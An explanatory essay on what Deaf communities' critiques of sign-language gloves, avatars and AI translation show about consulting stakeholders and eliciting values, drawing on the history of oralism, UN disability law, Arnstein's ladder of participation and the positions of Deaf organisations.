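# What Deaf community critiques of sign-language technology teach about eliciting stakeholder values

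## What are sign languages, and what does eliciting stakeholders' values mean?

Sign-language technology is any system that recognises, translates or generates signing. Engineers have built such systems since the 1980s, including sensor gloves, animated avatars and, more recently, models that recognise signing from video. Deaf people and their organisations have often rejected these systems, and have repeatedly complained that nobody asked them what they wanted before the work began. Their objections are relevant to the wider question in artificial intelligence (AI) of how developers should find out what a system ought to do, and whom they should ask.

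### How sign languages carry meaning

Sign languages are natural languages, meaning that nobody designed them. According to WALS's *Sign Languages*, a chapter in an atlas of the world's languages, they arise wherever enough deaf people gather to form a community. Each has its own vocabulary and grammar, so American Sign Language (ASL) is a separate language from both English and British Sign Language (BSL). Belgium and Spain each have two sign languages. Worldwide counts are rough. Deaf Museums' *Sign Languages (N)* gives a range of 138 to 300, while Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) gives more than 200. Some sign languages have very few users. McEvoy (2026), in *Perceptions of Deaf education in the Deaf community*, reports about 90 for Finland-Swedish Sign Language.

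The figure usually given for sign language users, 70 million, is also used for deaf people, many of whom do not sign. *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (Yin, Moryossef and colleagues, 2021) gives it as an upper figure for deaf people in the world, while Google DeepMind applies it to people who use sign languages.

A signer can convey several things at once with the hands, face, torso and the space in front of the body, while a speaker produces one word after another. Yin and colleagues point to this simultaneity as one reason ASL and English carry information at similar rates, even though an ASL sign takes about twice as long to produce as an English word. For example, one hand can sign "cup" while the other points at a particular cup. A signer can also assign an absent person to a spot in the air and refer back to them by pointing there, and the signs for some verbs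 move from the subject's place to the object's. To describe a crash, a signer may shape one hand as a vehicle, make it swerve, and drive it into something.

Non-manual markers are movements of the face, head and torso that carry grammar. In ASL, the signs YOU and DEAF mean "You are deaf" when the signer's face is neutral, but "Are you deaf?" when the signer raises the eyebrows and tilts the head forward. *Recognizing American Sign Language Nonmanual Signal Grammar Errors in Continuous Videos* (2020) lists this combination as the ASL marking for a yes/no question, and treats a sentence with NOT as ungrammatical if the signer leaves out the negative marking on the face and head. Non-manual markers also distinguish statements from questions in Indopakistani Sign Language. *Including Facial Expressions in Contextual Embeddings for Sign Language Generation* (2022) gives the example FATHER CAR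 EXIST, which can be a statement that the signer's father has a car or a question about whether he has one.

The words in capitals are glosses, which are written labels for individual signs, usually borrowed from a spoken language. Researchers rely on them because no sign language has a widely adopted written form. Glosses leave out a good deal of what is signed. The 2022 work on facial expressions gives an example from a German news broadcast, where the gloss REGEN ("rain") covers both "rain" and "heavy rain", although the signer visibly distinguishes them. The hands still convey most of the meaning, as *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) acknowledges, but some meanings are not expressed with the hands at all. A device that senses only the hands cannot recover those meanings, which is one problem with the sign-language glove, the best-known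 invention in this field.

### Deaf, deaf and the memory of Milan

Writers commonly use "Deaf" for people who share a sign language and a culture, and "deaf" for the physical condition of not hearing. Someone who loses their hearing at seventy, for example, is usually deaf but not Deaf. Usage varies, and several Deaf-run organizations write "deaf" throughout. "Signer" is a broader term that also includes hearing people who sign, such as interpreters and hearing children of deaf parents.

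Audism means treating hearing and speaking as the norm that deaf people should conform to. The campaign group Audism Free America (2010) defines it as the belief that hearing and speaking are superior to being Deaf, and says that a single meeting established it in institutions.

That meeting was the Second International Congress on the Education of the Deaf, held in Milan in September 1880. According to Deaf History Europe's *Milan 1880*, the Pereire Society organised it. The society strongly supported oralism, which meant teaching deaf children through speech and lip-reading and keeping signs out of the classroom. Gallaudet University's *MSS 79*, an archive guide, counts 164 members from eight countries. Historians have found no more than four deaf people among those present. Hutchison's *Oralism*, a study of Scottish deaf schools, quotes the key resolution, which cited "the incontestable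 superiority of speech over signs" and declared that the oral method "should be preferred". The wording was mild, but according to Hutchison the resolution effectively banned signing and shut deaf teachers out of many schools.

The Milan congress did not change everything at once. In Scotland, Glasgow's institution had already taken up oral teaching, but it responded to the congress's resolutions with "very grave doubts" about dropping signs, because most of its pupils came from poor families who could not keep a child at school long enough. It estimated that a pupil needed about six years to become proficient in signing and nine in lip-reading. Alexander Pender, headmaster at Aberdeen and the hearing son of signing deaf parents, visited an oral school in Ealing whose pupils included the children of a nobleman, a banker and a brewer. He judged the method too expensive for "the working man",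 but introduced some of it anyway. People with direct experience of deaf pupils had good evidence against an oral-only policy, but oralism continued to spread because, Hutchison argues, it looked like science and progress.

McEvoy dates oralism in Finnish deaf schools from about 1900 to 1970, and in Ireland from the 1940s and 1950s to the 1990s. Three of the 22 UK schools for deaf children that she lists still describe their method as oral. Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, so a school that forbids signing can leave a child without full access to any language in the years when children acquire one. Researchers call this language deprivation, and Yin and colleagues cite evidence that it has lifelong effects on thinking, schooling and emotional development.

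Organisers of the same series of congresses rejected the Milan resolutions in Vancouver in 2010, in a statement prepared with the local Deaf community. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Declaration of the 24th International Congress on the Education of the Deaf* (2025) renounced them again. In remarks that accompany the federation's *Joint Declaration*, its president told that congress that some people in the room still held to the ethos of Milan.

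This history helps explain why Deaf people might distrust engineers, though it doesn't show how much they do. Like the Milan delegates, a hearing team may arrive with a finished remedy, sincere intentions and a claim to be modern. There are also more recent reasons for suspicion. In a discussion paper on AI and BSL, the British Deaf Association reports frequent approaches from technology companies that hope to profit from a language they barely understand, often while applying for public money.

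### The duty to consult

"Nothing about us without us", the motto of the disability rights movement, has a legal counterpart in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 4(3), reproduced in UN ESCWA's *Article 4 General obligations*, requires governments that have joined the treaty to "closely consult with and actively involve persons with disabilities", including children, in decisions that concern them. Governments must do this through representative organisations.

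The obligation applies to states, so it covers a ministry that funds a signing avatar or buys one for hospitals. It does not directly bind a company spending its own money, although another paragraph of the article requires states to act against discrimination by private enterprises.

In *General comment No. 7* (2018), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets what the treaty it monitors requires of consultation. Consultation should begin early and contribute to the final product. Authorities should give priority to organisations that disabled people lead and govern, as distinct from charities that provide services "for" them and may have interests of their own. Afterwards, officials must explain how they considered the views they received and why they decided as they did. States can dispute these details because a general comment does not bind them as the treaty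 does.

The World Federation of the Deaf takes this duty further. It holds that deaf people should "participate and lead" in developing AI tools that use national sign languages, and that excluding Deaf communities from sign-language research breaches Article 4(3) and Article 21, which covers language and expression. It argues both that deaf people have rights under a disability treaty and that they are the community from which these languages come. Their connection to the languages matters for technology because it gives Deaf people a claim over how others use the language, as well as over the services they receive.

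### The alignment problem and value elicitation

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people actually want from it. A developer has to specify an aim in a form that can guide the system, such as a score to maximise, a set of examples or a list of written principles. The developer also has to learn from someone what that aim should be.

A sign-language recognition system can meet its specification and still lose part of what a signer says. Suppose a team trains a system to name the correct gloss for each sign. If a signer asks "Are you deaf?" and the system outputs YOU DEAF, it gets full marks, even though the output doesn't show that the signer asked a question. Better engineering won't fix this as long as the system is scored only on glosses. Someone who signs could have pointed out the problem before training began.

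A system can also do what its developers specified and still be the wrong thing to build. The British Deaf Association uses "misaligned" in roughly this sense when it warns against AI for BSL that draws resources away from signers' own priorities, weakens their community or damages the language. An accurate translation system could do all of this, for instance if a hospital bought one and stopped booking the interpreters its deaf patients preferred.

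Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people want or think is right, so that a system can act accordingly. Examples include surveys, interviews, public meetings, and the common practice of asking people which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Stakeholders are the people a system affects, whether or not they use it or pay for it. For a signing avatar, they include deaf viewers, interpreters whose work it may replace, and a hearing doctor talking with a deaf patient.

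An elicitation procedure can fail without its results showing it. Deaf people differ widely in how comfortably they read and write, so a questionnaire in written English will reach some of them and miss others. Results can also mislead because of the option set, meaning the alternatives open to people when they answer. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) described surveys in poor American neighbourhoods which kept finding that housewives most wanted "tot-lots", small playgrounds for children. Most of the women did not know what else they could have asked for, and assumed that a modest request stood the best chance. Arnstein argued that playgrounds might have ranked lower had the women known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. Their answers may have been sincere, but they were a poor guide to what the women wanted most.

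### When people have a say, and how much

A technology project passes through five stages, and each one settles matters that are expensive to reopen later.

| Stage | What the team settles | In sign-language work |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | What to build, for whom and for what use | Whether to translate at all, and in which direction |
| Data and design | What the system learns from and how it represents it | Whose signing appears in the videos; whether the labels record the face |
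| Prototype | What the first working version can do | Which signs and situations it handles |
| Testing | Who judges it, and by what measure | Deaf signers' judgements, or an automatic score |
| Release | Where people may use it, and under what safeguards | Web searches, or medical appointments as well |

Problem framing is easy to overlook because it often happens before anyone thinks of the work as a project. The British Deaf Association observes that most effort on British Sign Language (BSL) goes into translation from English, on the assumption that deaf people "need" access to messages from the hearing majority, and calls this a political choice. A Deaf tester who receives the finished translator can comment on its handshapes but cannot reverse the direction of translation.

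Asking early is not enough, because a team can still ignore the answer. Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its Model Cities programme of urban renewal, ranked forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how much power they gave ordinary people. At the bottom are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use the appearance of participation to win support or to "cure" the participants. She classed the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because people may hear, speak or even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Real power begins at the sixth rung, partnership, where citizens can negotiate. With delegated power they hold most of the seats or the dominant say, and with citizen control they run the programme.

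One of her cases shows how consultation can look like fuller participation than it is. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a grant proposal to some 300 residents, many of them angry that they had not helped draft it. The official in charge told them the meeting itself was "participation in planning" and called for a show of hands on each component of the proposal.

On this scale, the treaty's phrase "closely consult" sounds like the fourth rung, and "actively involve" goes higher. The UN committee's reading goes higher still, extending the duty to "partnerships, delegated power and citizen control", the names of Arnstein's top three rungs. The British Deaf Association also asks that signers be "primary, non-tokenistic decision-makers" about their language. Google DeepMind reports that Deaf people shaped its 2026 sign-to-text system from conception through data collection and user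 studies to impact assessment. The company's account lists the stages at which Deaf people took part, but leaves open which rung they stood on at each stage and whether they could have stopped the release.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder is crude. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that hiring people from the affected group can occur on any of them, either to use their skills or to keep them quiet. A Deaf employee on a project team is therefore weak evidence of Deaf control. The powerless also don't all share one opinion. Similarly, the UN committee says that umbrella organisations can speak for their member bodies on shared concerns but cannot represent each individual. A developer who gives a national Deaf association a real vote has still not heard from the deaf people outside it, or from members who disagree with its board.

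## Why did signers reject sign-language gloves?

A sign-language glove has sensors that track the wearer's hand, and its inventors intend it to turn signing into text or speech. New gloves have usually met with warm press coverage and a poor reception from signers. When Erard (2017) surveyed the gloves in the *Atlantic* article *Why Sign-Language Gloves Don't Help Deaf People*, no team had yet brought one to market.

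### From single letters to whole signs

Gary Grimes, an engineer at Bell Labs, made an early version of the glove in 1983 for entering data into a computer. It used the American Manual Alphabet, the 26 hand gestures that ASL signers use to spell English words. Five years later, James Kramer and Larry Leifer of Stanford University announced a "talking glove", which Erard identifies as the first intended to help deaf and hearing people converse. The system cost $3,500, not including the sensor glove.

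Sign-language gloves drew wider attention in 2001, when Ryan Patterson, a high-school student in Colorado, fitted ten sensors to a leather golf glove and had a computer display the letters he spelled. He won the grand prize at an international science fair and a $100,000 scholarship. The US government's institute for research on deafness praised the glove in an article the following year, but mentioned only at the end that the glove handled single letters. Signers mainly fingerspell words that come from English, so a device that reads only fingerspelling misses most of ASL.

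Jose Hernandez-Rebollar, a hearing doctoral student at George Washington University, tried to recognise whole signs with his AcceleGlove. *A New Instrumented Approach For Translating American Sign Language* (Hernandez-Rebollar, Kyriakopoulos and Lindeman, 2004) describes each step of the process. Sensors on the glove measure how the fingers and palm tilt relative to gravity, while a jointed frame on the arm measures where the hand is. The wearer presses one button to mark the start of a sign and another to mark its end. Software then breaks the sign into a starting pose, a movement and a finishing pose, and compares these with a stored list of signs. It narrows the list by starting handshape and palm direction, then by starting position on or near the body, then by movement and finishing pose. As soon as only one sign remains, a speech synthesiser says the corresponding English word.

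With one person signing, the system correctly identified 30 one-handed signs 98% of the time and 176 signs about 94% of the time. The small vocabulary helped a great deal, because almost all of the 30 signs had a starting pose that no other sign on the list shared, so the software could usually stop after the first checks. A sign that needs all five checks (two postures, two locations and a movement) is harder, because the software has to get every one right. The team's average success rates were 84% for hand posture, 98.1% for location and 92% for movement. Multiplying the rates for the five checks gives about a 62% chance of identifying such a sign correctly. The comparison with 98% is rough, since the averages come from several people and the 98% from one. Still, as the vocabulary grows, more signs resemble each other and more of them need every check.

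The team also narrowed the task by defining ASL's vocabulary as the set of "purely manual gestures" that carry meaning. This definition left out the face and body, as the team acknowledged earlier systems had also done.

Hernandez-Rebollar told CBS News, in *Talking Glove Speaks For The Deaf*, that he wanted to make something deaf people could use in everyday life. He expected to have a right-hand glove on sale within a year and a two-handed version ready in 2005. By 2006, when The GW Hatchet published *GW scientist develops sign-language glove*, he had concluded there was no market yet for translation hardware. He hoped instead to place the glove in his university's ASL classes, which made people learning to sign its likely customers.

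Andy Lange, then president of the National Association of the Deaf, gave CBS News an objection to the whole idea of sign-language gloves. He said that some deaf people regard deafness as another way of life and think nobody should use artificial means to overcome it. Later critics rarely went that far. In *The tech industry can do better*, the Deaf writer Leahy called gloves impractical, but she uses a cochlear implant (a surgically implanted hearing device) as well as ASL. She also listed video phones, vibrating alarm clocks and flashing doorbells among the technology that Deaf people rely on.

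### SignAloud and the open letter

In April 2016 Navid Azodi and Thomas Pryor, second-year students at the University of Washington, won a $10,000 Lemelson-MIT Student Prize for a pair of gloves called SignAloud. According to the university's announcement, sensors in each glove record the hand's position and movement and send the data wirelessly to a computer, which uses statistical regressions to look for a matching gesture. If it finds one, a loudspeaker plays the associated word or phrase. Azodi described the gloves as a "bridge" between ASL users and everyone else, and said both inventors considered communication a human right.

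The demonstration video spread quickly among hearing people. In *Deaf People Don't Need New Communication Tools*, Lu (2016) wrote that all his hearing friends shared it on Facebook and claimed the gloves would revolutionise Deaf people's lives.

Lance Forshay, who directed the University of Washington's ASL programme, told Erard that he had at first not wanted to deal with SignAloud because he had seen the same fad so many times. He also felt "somehow betrayed" because the inventors had evidently not checked with the Deaf community, or even with the ASL teachers at their own university. After the national and international press covered the story, he gathered comments from Deaf people and wrote an open letter with Kristi Winter, an ASL lecturer, and Emily M. Bender, a linguistics professor.

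They addressed the letter, dated 23 May 2016, to the university's news office, which had promoted SignAloud as a translation device. They wrote that they were not criticizing the two students and that the students' technology had the potential to help people.

Signers argued on linguistic grounds that the gloves could not do what the publicity promised. An ASL sign combines a handshape, a location, a palm direction, a movement and a facial expression, and the signs LATE and NOT-YET differ only in facial expression. If a nurse asks whether a glove wearer has taken her tablets and the wearer signs NOT-YET, the loudspeaker may play "late". In some two-handed signs, an object such as a table can replace one hand, and a glove cannot detect the object. Even if the system identified every sign correctly, a string of English words in ASL order would not be a translation. Jeremy Quiroga, a Deaf artist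 who teaches ASL, reported that he could not understand the inventors' signing in the video until he turned on the captions.

Forshay, Winter and Bender considered these errors less serious than the audism they saw in the publicity. Communication should work in both directions, but SignAloud could not turn spoken English into ASL. They called the gloves a convenience for hearing people, because the signer had to put them on, connect the equipment and sign, while the hearing person only had to listen. They also objected to the belief that a sign language is a spoken language expressed with the hands, which makes translation look like simply swapping signs for words. Similar assumptions appear in the engineering literature. *A Review on Systems-Based Sensory Gloves for Sign Language Recognition*, a 2018 survey, lists "a limited vocabulary" among the "defects" of sign language and concludes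 that people who cannot speak need a translator device.

The letter's remaining charge was cultural appropriation, which it described as members of a dominant group taking parts of a minority's culture for their own benefit. The students had received a prize and the university had received good publicity for work on a minority language, and none of that language's users had taken part. This charge is the most debatable part of the letter, because nobody is in a position to license the use of a language, and many hearing interpreters, teachers and linguists earn a living from ASL. Forshay, Winter and Bender did not object to that. They contrasted appropriation with appreciation, which includes learning what a practice means to a community and supporting its members' efforts to share it. They objected to people being rewarded for work on a language without involving its users, and they connected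 this to a long history in which schools forbade signing while hearing people profited from research on those who signed.

They asked the university to adopt guidelines for research and publicity about minority groups, and to put interested students in touch with Deaf collaborators. Nineteen colleagues endorsed the letter, and so did Azodi and Pryor.

The inventors' views had changed within weeks. Earlier that month, in an interview reported by KQED, Azodi had responded to critics by saying that he and Pryor were by no means trying to impose anything on Deaf culture. KPBS (2016) reported from the same interview that they were now working more closely with ASL users and learning how facial expressions carry meaning. In a statement for the open letter, Azodi went further, writing that it was not his job, as a hearing person, to determine what is accessible to Deaf people. The ASL staff could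 have told the pair most of this before they started, but they had already built a prototype, released a video and won a prize by the time Azodi wrote his statement.

### What does 98.63% accuracy measure?

The open letter was used again in 2017, after *The Language of Glove* (O'Connor, Fach and colleagues, 2017) presented a glove from the University of California, San Diego, that recognised the 26 letters of the manual alphabet. A technology site dropped the word "alphabet" from its headline, and reports of a glove that "translates sign language" spread from there. Carol Padden, a deaf linguist and a dean at the university, passed the letter to the dean of engineering. Darren Lipomi, who had led the project, then corrected the paper's wording and urged other researchers to take more care.

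Erard found that helping deaf people had been something of an afterthought for Lipomi's team. Lipomi said he had wanted to show soft electronic materials working with cheap wireless circuits, and had chosen the alphabet because its 26 standardised gestures were a hard test for the sensors. This helps explain why researchers keep making gloves, since signing gives a materials laboratory a convenient benchmark and gives the public a reason to care. Projects also commonly present results on a benchmark as if they were a finished product. *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* (2024) criticises those that advertise "translation" when they recognise only fingerspelling or a few isolated signs.

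In June 2020 a team led by Jun Chen, a bioengineer at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published a more advanced glove in *Nature Electronics*. Stretchable sensors made of conductive yarn run along each finger and send signals to a circuit board on the wrist, which passes them to a phone. According to the engineering school's press release, *Wearable-Tech Glove Translates Sign Language into Speech in Real Time* (UCLA Samueli, 2020), the system recognised 660 signs, including every letter and the digits from 0 to 9, and spoke about one word per second. The team reported 98.63% accuracy. Four deaf ASL users tested the glove, repeating each gesture 15 times. DeafDigest (2020), a newsletter for deaf readers, asked why there were only four when so many deaf people live in Los Angeles.

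The figure of 660 is almost certainly a count of recordings of a much smaller number of signs. Inverse's *Sign language glove turns hand movement into words* reports that the team trained its software on 440 items and tested it on the other 220. If all 660 had been different signs, the software would have been tested only on signs it had never encountered. At 15 recordings for each gesture, 660 recordings would cover 44 gestures. If each of the four wearers made 15 recordings of every gesture, they would cover only 11, which is too few for the alphabet. ASL has thousands of signs, far more than either number. An accuracy of 98.63% on 220 test items amounts to three mistakes.

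The score therefore measures how often the software chooses the right label for a single, separate gesture from a short list. That is a real achievement for the sensors, but a conversation requires a good deal more:

- Signers don't pause between signs, and the shape of one sign often anticipates the next. Even if the glove kept its accuracy in continuous signing, it would get through a ten-sign sentence without an error only about 87% of the time.
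- A correct label for GIVE leaves out the direction of the verb, and so who gave something to whom.
- Conversation also depends on non-manual markers. Chen's team did place adhesive sensors between the testers' eyebrows and beside their mouths, which goes some way towards meeting this criticism, but the 98.63% refers to hand gestures.
- The hearing person will answer, and the glove does nothing to make the answer accessible.
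- The signer bears all the effort. She wears the gloves, the wrist board and perhaps the facial sensors, and the person she is talking to wears nothing.

Teams could learn about the last two problems by asking users, but few do so systematically. *Innovations in Deaf Health Care Communication*, a review of sign recognition systems for health care, found only two studies with a structured evaluation of users' experience, one with 12 participants and the other with 5.

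By August 2020, Joseph Hill, who teaches in the ASL and interpreting department at Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), had replied in the same journal with an article titled "Do deaf communities actually want sign language gloves?" (RIT, *Hill publishes article in ‘Nature’*, 2020). Even a high recognition rate would not show whether deaf communities want the gloves.

Other deaf researchers doubted that there was much demand. *New glove translates sign language to speech in real time* (Smith, 2020) quotes Gabrielle Hodge of University College London, who called the technology "redundant". She said that deaf signers already communicate with non-signers by phone, pen and paper, or clear gestures, and that there is nothing wrong with those methods. Fox News quoted Julie Hochgesang, a linguist at Gallaudet University who uses ASL, as saying that signing gloves pigeonhole deaf people and "put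 the communication burden" on them.

Chen's team had done more than the SignAloud inventors. It tested the glove with deaf signers, tried to capture facial expressions, and thanked a UCLA linguist for advice on how to avoid describing deaf people in terms of deficits. These steps affected the design, the testing and the paper's wording, but the glove's purpose was still to turn signs into speech for people who don't sign.

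### Who wanted the gloves?

Chen, one of the inventors, told Danesh (2020), in *Glove developed by UCLA researchers translates American Sign Language to speech*, that at six he had struggled to talk with a friend who had trouble hearing, and had wanted to solve the problem ever since. He also said that parents had asked how to buy the glove for their hard-of-hearing children. Mark-Anthony Valentín, a hard-of-hearing student with deaf parents, told Danesh that the glove would have trouble with dialects but could have some uses, especially if it became faster.

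In the CBS News report, Corinne Vinopol, whose laboratory hosted much of the work on the AcceleGlove, suggested that a glove might help deaf children of Spanish-speaking immigrants communicate with their parents. The children learn ASL and English at school while their parents speak Spanish, so the two gradually lose any shared means of communication. A glove that translated signs into spoken Spanish might help the parents understand their children, but it would not help the children understand the replies.

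Gloves may suit some people outside the signing community better than they suit Deaf signers. The Abnormal Diversity blog post *signing gloves useful for aac* (2017) argues that a glove would let people who sign because they have difficulty speaking address anyone who understands English without an interpreter, although it would not help those whose motor difficulties make their signs unclear. The BrightSign glove, designed by Hadeel Ayoub, fits this use. According to Communications of the ACM's *Technology for the Deaf*, its users record their own gestures and assign a word or phrase to each. The glove therefore doesn't have to interpret ASL grammar. The company reported about 700 advance orders, which is evidence of interest but not of lasting use.

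Inventors can easily find interest in a device after they have settled on it. A Ukrainian team won $25,000 from Microsoft in 2012 for its EnableTalk glove. In remarks quoted in Patheos' *EnableTalk Gloves Worn on the Wrong Hand?*, the team recalled that hearing-impaired athletes at its school had "later" confirmed the need. When researchers asked more open questions, the answers were less favourable. *American Sign Language Recognition Using RF Sensing* (2020) reports that the seven Deaf members of a focus group were frustrated with gloves, which they described as inaccurate and invasive. The group was small, and the researchers had some stake in the result because they were developing a radar-based alternative, but the testimony agrees with what Deaf critics were writing independently.

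### Would better engineering answer the objections?

Critics of sign-language gloves have complained that the gloves don't work, that they solve the wrong problem, and that they take credit and money from Deaf people. News reports often treat these as a single complaint, but a technical improvement may settle one without settling the others.

The complaint that the technology doesn't work is the one that better engineering can do most to address. Grieve-Smith's *Ten reasons why sign-to-speech is not going to be practical* (2016), a linguist's response to SignAloud, gave nine reasons that concerned the difficulty of the task. One was that nobody could yet speak English into an app and get fluent Pashto back. Speech translation has improved greatly since then, and camera-based sign translation reached phones in 2026. Gloves have benefited less, because a sensor on the hand cannot observe the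 face, and the most promising technical fix has been to replace them. One 2026 system uses rings instead, but in AI Nexus Daily's *AI Rings on Fingers Can Interpret Sign Language* (2026), one of its developers cautions that the rings do not yet capture facial grammar, mouthing, body posture or the use of space.

Grieve-Smith's tenth reason was a question about what sign-to-speech technology is for. The disability advocate Liz Jackson later coined the term "disability dongle" for a well-meant, elegant device for a problem disabled people did not have. Leahy made much the same criticism of SignAloud. She wrote that Deaf people have long had ways to express themselves to non-signers and typically have more trouble understanding the speech around them, so captioning would help them more. Rachel Kolb, a deaf doctoral student, told Erard that her friends dreamed of glasses that would caption everything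 hearing people say. Even a perfectly accurate glove would not help deaf people understand speech. An engineer could add captions for the hearing person's replies, but a phone can display them without a glove.

Some deaf people do want sign-to-speech technology, so the "wrong problem" criticism is too sweeping if it is meant to cover all of them. One commenter on Grieve-Smith's post had founded MotionSavvy with three other deaf people to translate signing with depth-sensing cameras. He agreed that SignAloud was silly but called the post an insult to people who really needed such technology. He argued that interpreters were too expensive and that deaf Americans had access to them only because the law required it, and he asked what people in other countries were supposed to do. Respondents to *Nothing about us without us* (2025), a survey of deaf and hard-of-hearing people in many countries,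 also saw potential for greater access and independence, though many worried about inaccurate translation and research dominated by hearing people. The criticism applies most strongly to inventors who assume a need without finding out who has it.

No improvement in accuracy would answer the complaint about credit and money. A glove that worked perfectly could make the imbalance worse, because there would be more to gain. In *A Wearable Sign-to-Speech Translation System*, Chen's team counted more than 200 media outlets that had covered its work, and the University of California's licensing page for the invention, *A Fully Integrated Stretchable Sensor Arrays for Wearable Sign Language Translation*, names Chen as the inventor. The complaint about money is harder to establish. Most of the known rewards are prizes, scholarships and publications, and there is no evidence that the prize money would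 otherwise have paid for interpreters or captions. Deaf people could share in the credit if they joined these teams as engineers and inventors. Howard Rosenblum, then head of the National Association of the Deaf, told Communications of the ACM that some companies employed deaf engineers and scientists, but that they were the exception.

MotionSavvy shows why the complaints need separate answers. Its founders were deaf, so nobody could accuse them of taking credit from a community they didn't belong to. Other commenters on Grieve-Smith's post still asked how the system handled non-manual markers and the use of space, and whether sign-language experts had evaluated it. One dismissed it as one-way communication for hearing people's benefit.

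## Which uses of sign-language technology do Deaf people accept, and which do they refuse?

Since 2018, several Deaf organisations have published positions on AI translation and on signing avatars, the animated figures that present information in a sign language. They accept these systems for some purposes and refuse them for others. Surveys of individual signers show a similar pattern, but also disagreements that rarely appear in organisations' statements.

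### What the organisations accept and refuse

Two of these positions appeared a week apart in March 2018. The first came from the Adviescommissie Vlaamse Gebarentaal, the official committee that advises the Flemish government on Flemish Sign Language. Its *Advice on European research project CONTENT4ALL* (2018) responded to plans for an avatar that would interpret Flemish television. The World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) then issued a joint statement on avatars in general with WASLI, the international body for sign language interpreters. They expressed concern about how public authorities were deciding where to use avatars (WFD and WASLI, 2018).

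By 2025 the subject had widened to AI. The British Deaf Association published its discussion paper on BSL in April and said it was neither for nor against AI in principle. *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025), written for the European Union of the Deaf, set out an ethical framework and eleven principles. The organisation published them in August and revised them in September.

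| Organisation | Accepts or welcomes | Limits or questions | Refuses or warns against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviescommissie Vlaamse Gebarentaal | Automated announcements in places such as airports and railway stations | Further research, if Deaf organisations and deaf academics take part in every phase | Interpreter-avatars in any programme by the Flemish public broadcaster, above all news, children's programmes and emergency reports |
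| WFD and WASLI | Recorded, unchanging customer information, such as where to queue at a station or check in at a hotel | Only if deaf people have advised on the signed sentences, and nothing is live or interactive | Avatars in place of human signers, especially for news, public emergencies and political announcements |
| British Deaf Association | Station displays, which appear to work; translation of many more websites | Courtrooms and medical appointments, where it asks whether the quality will be reliable enough | Systems that divert resources from signers' priorities or damage BSL and its community |
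| Venade, for the European Union of the Deaf | AI as an addition to interpreters, when deaf people choose it freely | Deaf professionals must lead development, and users must know when AI produced the signing | AI imposed in place of interpreters, particularly in education, justice, health, politics and employment |

Three of the four accept signing on screens at railway stations. The Flemish committee explained that station announcements don't involve translation, because the system plays the right message from the operator's limited set, as loudspeakers already do with synthetic speech. Deaf people can therefore check every sentence before a passenger sees it. The British Deaf Association similarly distinguishes recorded material, which allows quality checks, from live interpreting, which leaves no time for them.

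Websites are harder to classify. The British Deaf Association thinks AI could greatly increase the number of pages available in BSL, and calls this a potentially tremendous step forward. But people may use a government website to find out how to appeal against a benefits decision or when to take a child to hospital. Developers can check such a page in advance, as they can a station announcement, but an error they miss could do much more harm.

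WFD and WASLI gave four reasons why avatars could not interpret live. Words and signs often don't match one to one. Human interpreters prepare for an assignment and consider their audience, which software could not do. Digital collections of signs were incomplete, particularly for regional and social variants. Avatars worked in only one direction, from speech to signing. All four reasons describe the technology of 2018, so better systems could weaken them, and some of the gaps have already narrowed. WASLI represents interpreters, whose jobs avatars might threaten. That is a reason to check the arguments carefully, although anyone who knows a sign language can confirm that words and signs often don't match.

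Venade's principles depend less on the state of the technology. He argues that deaf people have freedom of choice only if they have several good options, including human ones. A hospital that offers a deaf patient only an avatar gives her no choice, however well the avatar signs. He also wants complaint channels in national sign languages, and would bar developers from training systems on interpreters' signing, because he thinks the data should come from deaf native signers. Signly, a company that provides sign-language translation for websites, supported the work with a fellowship. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but Venade's conditions would also restrict companies like it.

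### Content4All and the programmes signers had asked for

Content4All, the research project that prompted the Flemish advice, ran for three years with a €3.5 million European grant. Its partners came from Switzerland, Britain, Germany and Belgium, and included the Belgian public broadcaster VRT. They planned to build a three-dimensional avatar resembling a human interpreter, partly by applying machine learning to recordings of Flemish Sign Language. VRT hoped to make more of its output accessible by using the avatar for news, weather forecasts and emergency reports.

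The committee learned about the project at a VRT information session in November 2017, after work had begun. It found that no Deaf organisation was a partner and that nobody on the project's advisory board knew a sign language. The project team had told Flemish Deaf organisations that it would go ahead no matter what.

The committee also thought the project had the wrong aim. VRT already showed a human interpreter on its seven o'clock news, but many deaf viewers could not fully follow the interpretation. They had repeatedly asked instead for programmes that deaf people made and presented in Flemish Sign Language. Even an avatar as good as a human interpreter would therefore have given them more of a service that many already found inadequate. The committee objected to using avatars for emergency broadcasts because a wrong translation could lead to deaths.

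It advised the partners to consult Deaf organisations in every phase, adjust the use of the grant accordingly, and concentrate on uses such as automated announcements, but did not ask them to abandon the project. According to the committee's annual report, Adviescommissie Vlaamse Gebarentaal's *Werkingsverslag 2018* (2022), the broadcaster VRT acknowledged in December 2018 that the project had started badly, with too little dialogue, and said it would try to make adjustments. The committee was pleased that its advice had had an effect.

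VRT's revised plan began with research into what deaf people watched, followed by a pilot and a test with Deaf viewers. The research would cover how the Deaf community felt about a possible avatar and in what contexts the technology could be useful. Because both questions were about the avatar, a viewer who wanted a deaf newsreader could reject the avatar but could not add a newsreader to the list of things the project might build. The broader question of what signing VRT should broadcast was left to a separate evaluation, planned for 2019 with a budget of about €43,100. That budget and the avatar project's paid for very different kinds of work, but comparing them still shows how little money went to the question signers had raised themselves.

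### What makes a use low-stakes?

A use is low-stakes when a mistranslation does little harm and people can easily correct it. In a high-stakes use, an error can damage someone's health, legal position, education or livelihood. Developers have begun to apply this distinction. The European project SignON dropped some planned uses after feedback from users, and Google wrote limits into its 2026 release.

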